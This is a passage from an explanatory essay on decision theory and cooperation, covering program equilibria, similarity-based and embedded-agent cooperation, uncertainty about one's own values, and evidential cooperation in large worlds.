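Being nearly certain doesn't help if the remaining doubt is only about the program itself, not its copy. Suppose the program expects to cooperate, and thinks it would defect only because of a rare hardware fault that wouldn't affect its copy. Defecting would then be a sign that the fault had occurred, and the copy would still cooperate, so defecting appears to be worth 5. If the program expects to defect and thinks only a fault would make it cooperate, cooperating appears to be worth 0. EDT therefore recommends defecting in both cases. It recommends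 cooperation only if the agent is unsure of something it shares with the other player.

### Programs that read each other

Agents can avoid relying on such evidence if they can inspect each other. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code. One program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

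The program can get its own text for the comparison with the technique a quine uses to print its own. But it defects if the other program's text has even one extra space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. The paper's FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

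*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two FairBots cooperate instead of each waiting for the other to commit first. Let $P$ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof of $P$, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes $P$ true. The proof system can prove this implication, $\Box P \rightarrow P$, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves $P$, and both programs cooperate.

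The same theorem made the five-and-ten program take the smaller bill. It does no harm here because FairBot has no utilities and follows one rule without comparing its options, so a proof about its own behaviour can't mislead it about what would happen if it acted differently.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. If the proof system proves only truths, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. A player who submits a different program therefore gets 3 if FairBot cooperates and at most 1 if it doesn't.

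No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016; journal version 2019) extends the argument to programs that look only for proofs up to a certain length. A program can also simulate the other program and copy its choice. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever, but they can avoid this if each cooperates outright with some small probability every time it runs. Every chain of simulations then ends with a program that cooperates outright, and each earlier program in the chain copies that choice. The same kind of argument shows that such a program and FairBot would cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers this pairing.

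This kind of cooperation requires very little self-knowledge. The program needs access to its own code so that it can check what the other program would do against it, but it doesn't need information about its values or a prior estimate of what it will choose. Its owner doesn't have to accept EDT either. A causal decision theorist would also submit FairBot, because doing so causes the other program to cooperate. The main obstacle is transparency, since people can't show each other their source code and a company may not want to.

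### A noisy measure of similarity

Agents that can't read each other's code may still have some evidence of how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies players who observe a single number measuring how different their policies are. A typical policy is to cooperate if this number is at most some threshold $\theta$ and defect otherwise.

A simple case shows how accurate the measure has to be. Suppose both players see the same reading. If they have the same policy, the reading is below the threshold with probability $a$, and each expects $3a + (1 - a) = 1 + 2a$. If one of them switches to always defecting, that probability falls to $b$, and that player expects $5b + (1 - b) = 1 + 4b$. Switching gains nothing if $a$ is at least twice $b$. With $a = 0.9$, this holds as long as a constant defector is mistaken for a copy no more than 45% of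 the time.

Instead of always defecting, a player might cheat by lowering her threshold slightly and defecting in a few more cases. The measure could fail to detect such a small change. Cooperation is stable only if the measure also responds strongly enough to small changes.

Under certain assumptions about the measure, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it is rational to be more cooperative when the measured difference is small than when it is large. They also show that if one player acts exactly as it would after a large difference, the two play an equilibrium of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect.

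A player in this setting doesn't need to know anything about its own code, as long as it actually follows the threshold policy and the reading reflects this. As with FairBot, a causal decision theorist can accept the argument, because a player's policy affects the reading the other player sees.

### Agents that include themselves in what they are unsure about

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that have neither code to read nor a measure of similarity, so they have to work out from experience how alike they are. Each agent has credences over *universes*, which are complete hypotheses about how the agent will act and what it will observe in response. It therefore predicts its own actions and its observations with a single model, whereas Self-AIXI uses two.

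Let $w(\lambda \mid h, a)$ be the agent's credence in universe $\lambda$ after history $h$ and its own action $a$. Its prediction of the next observation $e$ is

$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h, a)\,\lambda(e \mid h, a)$$

The credences depend on $a$, so the agent's action is evidence about which universe it lives in, including what the other agents are like. The agent chooses the policy that is best according to these predictions, which is a form of EDT. A CDT agent would update its credences only on what it observed. The predictions are well defined only if the agent gives nonzero probability to every action it could take, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of uncertainty*.

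They illustrate the approach with a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting the other player and 0 for being exploited. Each agent cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to cooperate out of fear of retaliation. Neither agent knows its own policy. Each gives prior credence $\alpha$ to the two policies being the same and $1 - \alpha$ to their being unrelated.

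Let $A$ be an agent's current credence that the other is a copy, and $c$ its credence that an unrelated agent would cooperate this round. Cooperating is worth $2[A + (1-A)c]$ and defecting is worth $1 + 2(1-A)c$. The agent should therefore cooperate as soon as $A$ is above one half. (With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the threshold would be between one third and one half, depending on $c$.)

The two agents have the same prior and the same way of calculating, so they always make the same choice, but they don't know this at first. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, so both begin by defecting. Each further round of mutual defection is evidence that they are copies, because a copy needs only one policy that defects that often, whereas two unrelated agents need two. If $m_k$ is the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first $k$ rounds against a player who defects, the odds that the other is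 a copy are

$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

For example, suppose that 5% of policies defect forever against a defector, and that in each round half of the other remaining policies cooperate for the first time and so drop out. Then $m_k$ = 0.05 + 0.95/2$^k$, which is about 0.109 after four rounds. The odds are now slightly better than even, so both agents cooperate in the fifth round, and every further match makes them more confident. If $\alpha$ had been below about 0.048, the odds would never have reached even, and the agents would have defected forever despite being identical.

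An agent that treats itself as separate from its environment can also end up cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives some credence to living in an environment that copies its actions. It begins to cooperate under the same kind of condition, but its reason is a false belief that its cooperation *causes* the other player's. CDT's argument for defecting therefore depends on the agent knowing that its choice has no effect on the other player, and a long run of matching choices could persuade it otherwise.

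### What the agents converge to

An agent can learn from experience in this way only if its prior gives positive weight to the universe it is actually in, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This is hard to meet because that universe contains the agent and others like it. Suppose each of two players has a list of strategies the other might use. One player's best strategy given her list may not be on the other's list. Adding it changes what is best for the other player, whose new strategy may be missing from the first list, and so on. The lists have to include the strategies of players who reason from those same lists. This is easy in the example because the agents either defect for a while and then cooperate, or defect forever, and the policies they consider include both patterns.

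If the condition holds, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities, including those of its own actions. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this theorem to show that ordinary Bayesian players of a repeated game approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

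Meulemans and colleagues define a counterpart, the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, for agents that belong to the universes they consider. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that if every agent has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and all agents can see each other's actions, their play comes arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in finite time, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

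The definition allows the agents to disagree about what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. In an *embedded equilibrium*, all the agents know each other's actual policies and share one rule for working out what an action nobody takes would have indicated. For two copies, the rule might come from a distribution that gives mutual cooperation probability 1 − $\varepsilon$ and mutual defection probability $\varepsilon$. Given that one copy defects, the other defects with probability 1, however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, though it is not a Nash equilibrium.

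Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium could. To prove that agents approach an embedded equilibrium, Meulemans and colleagues must also assume that the agents all start with the same beliefs.

### Would an agent expect others to resemble it?

The agents in the example cooperate only if $\alpha$ is large enough, so the argument needs a reason to think that it is. Meulemans and colleagues appeal to simplicity. Their ideal agent gives a universe a prior weight of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A universe with two identical agents can be produced by a short program, because the program can describe one agent and add that the other is the same.

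Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe an agent and 10 more to say that a second agent is its copy. A universe with two copies then has a weight of about $2^{-110}$, while one with two unrelated 100-bit agents has a weight of about $2^{-200}$. The agent should therefore think the other is much more likely to be its copy than to be any *particular* stranger. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this kind always links the agent's policy to its environment, whatever programming language is used to measure simplicity, and that some of these links are arbitrarily strong.

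But there could be nearly $2^{100}$ different strangers of that length, and their combined weight would be close to $2^{-100}$, about a thousand times the weight of the copy. Then $\alpha$ would be only about 0.001, far too low for the agents in the example. If specifying that the other agent is a copy took just one bit, $\alpha$ would be about one third. So a preference for simplicity makes an agent take the possibility of copies seriously, but whether that is enough for cooperation can depend on how many bits the language needs to specify a copy.

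Experience can also fail to correct an agent's mistaken belief about how similar another player is to it. Suppose an agent believes the other player is its copy, but that player is a simple program that always cooperates. The agent cooperates in every round, and so does the program, as the agent predicted. The agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. With the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, it gets 3 in every round when it could have had 5 by defecting.

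The problem is worse when agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring. Meulemans and colleagues show that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It therefore never departs from that behaviour, and never learns whether the belief is true. So the convergence theorem guarantees that agents come to predict correctly what will happen, but not that they are right about what would happen if they chose differently.

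Trying out other actions at random doesn't solve this, for the same reason as with the security guard. If two real copies explore using independent random numbers, one of them will sometimes get 5 by defecting alone, and may conclude that they are not alike. But if it then defected on purpose, its copy would do the same.

The ideal agents also cannot be built, because they rely on devices that no computer can implement. To meet the grain-of-truth condition for a class that includes every computable universe, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a similar device of their own, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. Their own device avoids a flaw of reflective oracles, which may assign arbitrary predictions to programs that never finish, but it requires every agent to have the same prior.

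The guarantee can fail for approximations. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and measures simplicity in an unfavourable language, it may never settle on the policy that is best by its own predictions, even with a grain of truth. The result covers Self-AIXI and refutes the conjecture by Catt and colleagues that their assumption about avoided acts fails only in exotic cases.

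Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in language models, which also predict actions and observations in a single sequence. Many AI agents run on the same model, so their choices may well be similar. But developers train these models on batches of separate episodes, not by updating on one continuous history. Researchers don't yet know whether such training can produce predictions as good as an ideal Bayesian agent's. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested were also poor at predicting themselves, so they may misjudge which other agents resemble them.

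By EDT's own standard, either overestimating or underestimating similarity can reduce an agent's expected payoff. With the original payoffs, an agent that takes $p$ to be 0.8 when it is really 0.6 will cooperate and get 1.8 on average, when defecting would have given it 2.6. If it takes $p$ to be 0.6 when it is really 0.8, it will defect and get 1.8, when cooperating would have given it 2.4.

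## How does uncertainty about one's own values change cooperation?

The players in a prisoner's dilemma know exactly what they want. Agents that are unsure of their own values may find it easier to cooperate, because an agent that might share the other side's goals has less reason to work against them. They may also find it harder, because they can't tell which trades would benefit them.

### Compromise without a deal

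Suppose two parties each have one unit of money to spend. A unit spent on goal A is worth 1 to anyone who values A and 0 to anyone who values B, and the reverse holds for goal B. A unit spent on a compromise project is worth 0.7 to anyone who values either goal. Each party benefits from the other's spending as well as its own.

If one party values A, the other values B, and both know their own values, each will spend its unit on its own goal and get 1. Each would get 1.4 if both compromised, but either could then gain another 0.3 by switching to its own goal, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

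Now suppose a party has a credence of $q$ that it values A and $1-q$ that it values B. Its unit is worth $q$ if it spends it on A, $1-q$ if it spends it on B, and 0.7 if it compromises. If $q$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, compromising is worth more than either alternative, so the party compromises even without a promise from the other party or evidence of what that party will do.

This assumes a common scale, on which goal A matters as much to someone who values A as goal B does to someone who values B. If B matters ten times as much, the party compromises only when $q$ is between about 0.81 and 0.96.

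Not knowing their values also leaves the parties worse off if they turn out to want the same thing. Two parties that knew they both valued A would get 2 each, compared with 1.4 from compromising. Let $s$ be the probability that their values differ. If each knows its own values and they can't make a binding deal, each expects $2(1-s) + s = 2 - s$. So they do better by not knowing their values only if $s$ is above 0.6.

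Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control should each give up some of the spending that offsets the other's and donate the money to a cause they both support. Each charity would have to trust the other to do its part. A donor who can't tell which side she is on doesn't need such a deal, because she already has reason to prefer the shared cause.

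### Trades that nobody can find

Suppose two parties have to settle two issues and will keep any deal they make. One party gives the first issue a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the other party has the opposite weights. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, each gets 0.8. But if neither party knows anything about its own weights, they can't tell this trade from the reverse trade, which would give each 0.2. They may as well split both issues evenly, which gives each 0.5.

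They don't need to know their weights for certain. If a party has credence $c$ that it cares more about the issue it would win, the trade is worth

$$0.8c + 0.2(1-c) = 0.2 + 0.6c$$

This is above 0.5 whenever $c$ is above one half. With $c$ = 0.7, for instance, the trade is worth 0.62.

Uncertainty about one's own values makes cooperation easier when the parties can see a good compromise but are tempted to abandon it, and harder when they would keep a deal but can't work out which deal to make.

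### Agreeing before anyone knows its values

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi imagined an observer who has to choose between societies without knowing which member of society she will be. She has an equal chance of being each of the $n$ members, and will have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she maximises her expected utility, she will choose the society with the highest value of

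$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i$$

This is the average utility of its members, so she chooses as a utilitarian would, even if she cares only about herself.

Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, identifies two doubtful assumptions in this argument. One is that the observer should give herself an equal chance of being each person. The other is that all observers would rank the possible positions alike. For example, they would have to agree on whether it is better to value A in a society devoted to A or to value B in a society devoted to B. If they disagree, each observer gets her own weighted sum, and there is no single answer. This is the problem of scaling candidate utility functions again, and not knowing who one will be doesn't solve it.

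Stuart Armstrong takes the idea further in the forum series *Acausal trade* (2017), which is about trade between agents that can't affect each other. He imagines "waiting souls", one for each utility function, who bargain before the universe begins. None of them knows whether an agent with its utility function will ever exist. If they gave every utility function equal weight, one whose agent had a one-in-a-billion chance of existing would count fully, but it would count for nothing if that chance fell to zero. Armstrong therefore thinks they would do best to weight each function by its agent's probability $p_i$ of existing, and maximise

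$$p_1U_1 + p_2U_2$$

Suppose agent 1 is certain to exist and agent 2 has a 10% chance of existing. Under this agreement, agent 1 would give up one unit of its own utility to increase agent 2's by more than 10 units, even if it knew that agent 2 didn't exist. Armstrong also describes an agreement that counts a utility function only if its agent exists, and a stricter one that agents join only if they expect to benefit once they know they exist. Both lead to less trade.

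Programs could be in much the same position as the waiting souls. Suppose a company installs the same program in many factories and tells it to maximise the output of whichever factory it is in. A copy doesn't know which factory it is in until it receives its first sensor reading. Before then, it could rewrite its goal as the sum of all the factories' outputs, each weighted by the probability that it is in that factory. Every copy would make the same change, since they all reason identically at that stage. But this works only if the program knows about the other copies and can change its goal before it receives any information.

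An agreement of this kind is easier if the parties agree on the odds of being in each position. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect such agreement in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). A *prior* is the set of credences someone has before considering any evidence. Hanson asks what she would have believed before knowing which priors she and others would end up with. If $q_i$ is this earlier set of beliefs and $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are everyone's actual priors, she is *pre-rational* if, for every event $E$,

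$$p_i(E) = q_i(E \mid p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

Suppose a woman is more optimistic about the economy than her brother because of a gene she inherited by chance. If she accepts that the gene has nothing to do with the economy, learning that she has it should not make her expect growth, so she can't consistently keep the extra optimism. People who agree about where their priors came from should therefore have the same priors.

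The argument doesn't extend to values in the same way. If another gene makes her prefer tea to coffee, she isn't wrong about anything when she orders tea. Hanson's condition may lead people to agree about how likely they were to have each set of values, but it doesn't determine how much weight they should give values they don't have.

### Learning too soon

Imagine two farmers with one field each. They know that one field will produce 100 sacks of grain and the other none, with an equal chance for each. Both value $x$ sacks at $\sqrt{x}$. If they agree to share the harvest, each is certain of 50 sacks, worth about 7.1. If they don't, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. But if someone tells them which field will produce the grain before they reach an agreement, the lucky farmer will refuse to share, so both would prefer beforehand not to be told.

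Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In a passage quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), Hirshleifer argues that a whole community should pay nothing to learn what the future holds. The post objects that this contradicts common sense, and the conclusion does depend on Hirshleifer's assumptions. In other settings, information also helps people prepare. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) describes an economic model in which public information makes it easier for people to protect themselves but harder for them to insure each other.

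The effect doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that learning leaves the agent's options unchanged. The news about the harvest removes an option from the unlucky farmer, because her neighbour no longer accepts the deal.

In an example from Oesterheld, one agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow, each will be able to press one of two buttons on a machine that makes only one flavour. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more to the other agent. Today, both agents consider each flavour equally likely. Suppose the first button sends one portion, and a portion is worth 2 to an agent if it is their favourite flavour and 1 if it isn't.

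- If both send cake to themselves, each expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.
- If they agree today to send all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour, that agent will get 2.2 portions, worth 4.4, and the other will get nothing. Each therefore expects 2.2.
- If they learn that the flavour is vanilla before they agree, the strawberry-lover will reject this deal, because it can get 1 by sending cake to itself. They could still agree to send cake to each other, which would give the strawberry-lover 1.2 and the vanilla-lover 2.4. The average is 1.8.

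The example works the same way if they know that the machine makes vanilla cake but don't yet know which of them prefers it. If they learn this before making a binding agreement, each loses 0.4 on average. But they have to learn it eventually to know where to send the cake, so they should make the agreement first and find out afterwards.

That order also helps the parties with two issues to settle. Before they study their own values, they can agree that each will win the issue it turns out to care about more, with a coin toss if both care more about the same one. If their weights are opposite, each gets 0.8. If their weights are the same, the winner of the toss gets 0.8 and the loser 0.2, which averages 0.5, the same as splitting both issues. So on average they can only gain from the agreement, provided they can commit to it and will report their weights honestly.

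### Cooperating with distant agents

Oesterheld's main proposal, now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, concerns agents that could never make such an agreement. He argues that the universe is probably so vast that it contains many civilisations that can't affect each other. Some of their members presumably reason much as we do. If so, an agent following evidential decision theory can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs, as it can with a similar player in the prisoner's dilemma.

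Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little of it left. She could do a little more for her own goal, or do a hundred times as much good by the standards of agents elsewhere who value art and knowledge. In another civilisation, someone who cares only about art lives among plenty of it and a lot of suffering she could easily relieve. If they think alike, each can take her own decision to help with the other's goal as evidence that the other will do the same. Oesterheld himself calls this an extraordinary claim. It depends on rejecting causal decision theory and on the size of the universe.

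Information about the other agents can easily undermine this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld imagines a game with 20 similar players in which each either gives every other player $2 or takes $5. If they all give, each gets $38, and if they all take, each gets $5. A postal worker who can predict everyone's choice tells each player that nearly all the others will take the money. Each player's choice is then no longer evidence about what the others will do, so she takes the money too. Real people seem to respond similarly. In experiments by Shafir and Tversky that Oesterheld cites, 97% of players defected when they knew the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know the other's choice.

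Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works out how much distant agents could gain when they are unsure of each other's values. Let $p(t' \mid t)$ be the credence of an agent with values $t$ that another agent has values $t'$. If there are very many agents, what an agent does for its own values in its own part of the universe hardly matters compared with what all the others do. A compromise then benefits agents with values $t$ if

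$$\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\,G_{t'} \;\ge\; p(t \mid t)\,L_t$$

Here $G_{t'}$ is how much agents with values $t$ gain when an agent with values $t'$ compromises, and $L_t$ is how much they lose when an agent with their own values does. An agent certain that everyone shares its values has nothing to gain from trade.

In Treutlein's simplest example, there are two sets of values, and each agent gives probability $p$ to any other agent sharing its own. Utility is the square root of the resources spent. If every agent spends a share $r$ on its own values and the rest on the other set, it expects each of the others to contribute

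$$p\sqrt{r} + (1-p)\sqrt{1-r}$$

Without trade, $r$ is 1 and this equals $p$. The best choice of $r$ raises it to $\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$. When $p$ is 3/4, each agent should spend 10% of its resources on the other set of values. The gains shrink quickly as $p$ rises, but more slowly if utility is the logarithm of the resources spent. The following figures come from Treutlein's formulas and assume a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

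| Probability that another agent shares one's values | Gain from trade, square root | Gain from trade, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

These agents know their own values. If none of them did, and each thought itself equally likely to have either set of values, they would all divide their resources evenly. Each would then expect about 0.71 from every other agent in the square-root case, whatever $p$ was. This beats no trade when $p$ is below 0.71, but never beats the best trade between agents that know their values. As with the two parties who each had a unit to spend, ignorance can replace a deal if agents often disagree, but it is wasteful if they mostly agree.

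An agent's own values are also evidence about how common those values are. Suppose 80% of agents hold one of two sets of values, A or B, the other 20% hold the other set, and either set is equally likely to be the common one. An agent that finds it values A should think that another agent values A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it then meets an agent that values B, the probability that the next agent values A falls to one half, because the two observations carry equal weight. An agent that doesn't know its own values can still be 68% confident that a stranger shares them, even though it thinks A and B are equally likely.

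Oesterheld makes a similar point against the objection that we know too little about distant agents to serve any values but our own. We don't know how common our own values are either, and people on Earth already disagree a lot. He suggests starting from human values and asking which of them biological and cultural evolution would also favour elsewhere. In the meantime, agents could support concerns that many of them probably share, such as welfare and freedom.

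It is harder to say what weight each set of values should get. Oesterheld considers putting the utility functions on a common scale and adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated, and prefers Nash's bargaining solution. But even then, some agents may do better by forming a smaller group. In one of his examples, agents 1 and 2 can each produce 3 units of utility for themselves, 2.5 for each of agents 1 and 2, or 2 for each of the three agents. Agent 3 can produce 3 for itself or 0.5 for each of the others. Nash's solution gives agents 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and agent 3 about 5.67. Agents 1 and 2 would get 5 each if they cooperated only with each other.

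This problem would disappear if the agents didn't know which of the three they were. An agent with an equal chance of being any of them would want agents 1 and 2 to help everyone and agent 3 to help itself. They would then get 4, 4 and 7, for an average of 5, the highest possible. But once agents 1 and 2 learned their positions, they would have even more reason to leave than under Nash's solution.

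Treutlein also assumes that the agents start with the same prior about who has which values. He warns that relaxing this assumption could reduce the gains further or break the analysis, so his model depends on something like the agreement that Hanson's argument supports.

### Values an agent merely might have had

In the introduction to *Acausal trade*, Armstrong sets aside the waiting souls. He holds that an agent has no responsibility to a utility function it could have had but doesn't. The title of another post in the series describes the alternative as "selling non-existence insurance too late". For example, someone who prefers tea, but would have preferred coffee if she had grown up elsewhere, has no reason to order coffee, because nobody who prefers coffee offered her anything in return.

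This objection doesn't apply to an agent that is still unsure of its values. If the agent has a credence of 0.4 that it values B, then B may be one of its own goals. It compromises because this best serves its own values, whatever they are, and not out of obligation to anyone else.

The objection is also weaker against an agent that committed before it learned its values. Oesterheld discusses *counterfactual mugging*, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. After tails, paying only loses money. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that was best before it learned the result. The strawberry-lover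 who learns that the machine makes vanilla cake has much the same reason to keep to the agreement.

The agent in counterfactual mugging wants money however the coin lands, so it can value both outcomes from one standpoint. If the coin had determined its values instead, it would need an earlier standpoint from which both sets of values mattered. The factory program has such a standpoint because its original instruction covers whichever factory it finds itself in. Demski's smoke-loving robots don't, since they never learned their utility functions, and neither does a person who has preferred tea for as long as she has had preferences.

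owencb (2015), in *Counterfactual trade*, suggests that people could still trade with those whose positions they might have had. Someone who helps a friend in trouble may think that the friend would have done the same for her, and treating others as one would like them to treat oneself could be a general form of this trade. It could also explain why people feel more obliged to those close to them, since it is easier to imagine changing places with a neighbour than with someone from a very different community.

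One commenter asks how anyone can trade with imaginary partners. owencb replies that the partners may be real people elsewhere in a vast universe, or that imagining them may be a convenient rule that benefits the real people who follow it. Another commenter points out that if the partners exist, this is ordinary acausal trade. That seems right, and the convenient rule also works only because real people follow it, so neither reply gives a reason to serve values that no agent has.

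Armstrong notes that without his assumption, acausal trade might lead every agent to maximise the same utility function, averaged over all the values that agents might have had. This average would give an agent very little to aim for, because every possible utility function has an opposite that ranks all outcomes in reverse, and the two would cancel out if they had equal weight. Some values have to count for more because an agent actually has them, or at least may have them. So Armstrong's objection seems correct for an agent that knows its values and was never in an earlier position where other values mattered to it. Such an agent may still have moral reasons to help others, but it can't derive them from what it would have wanted if it had been someone else.
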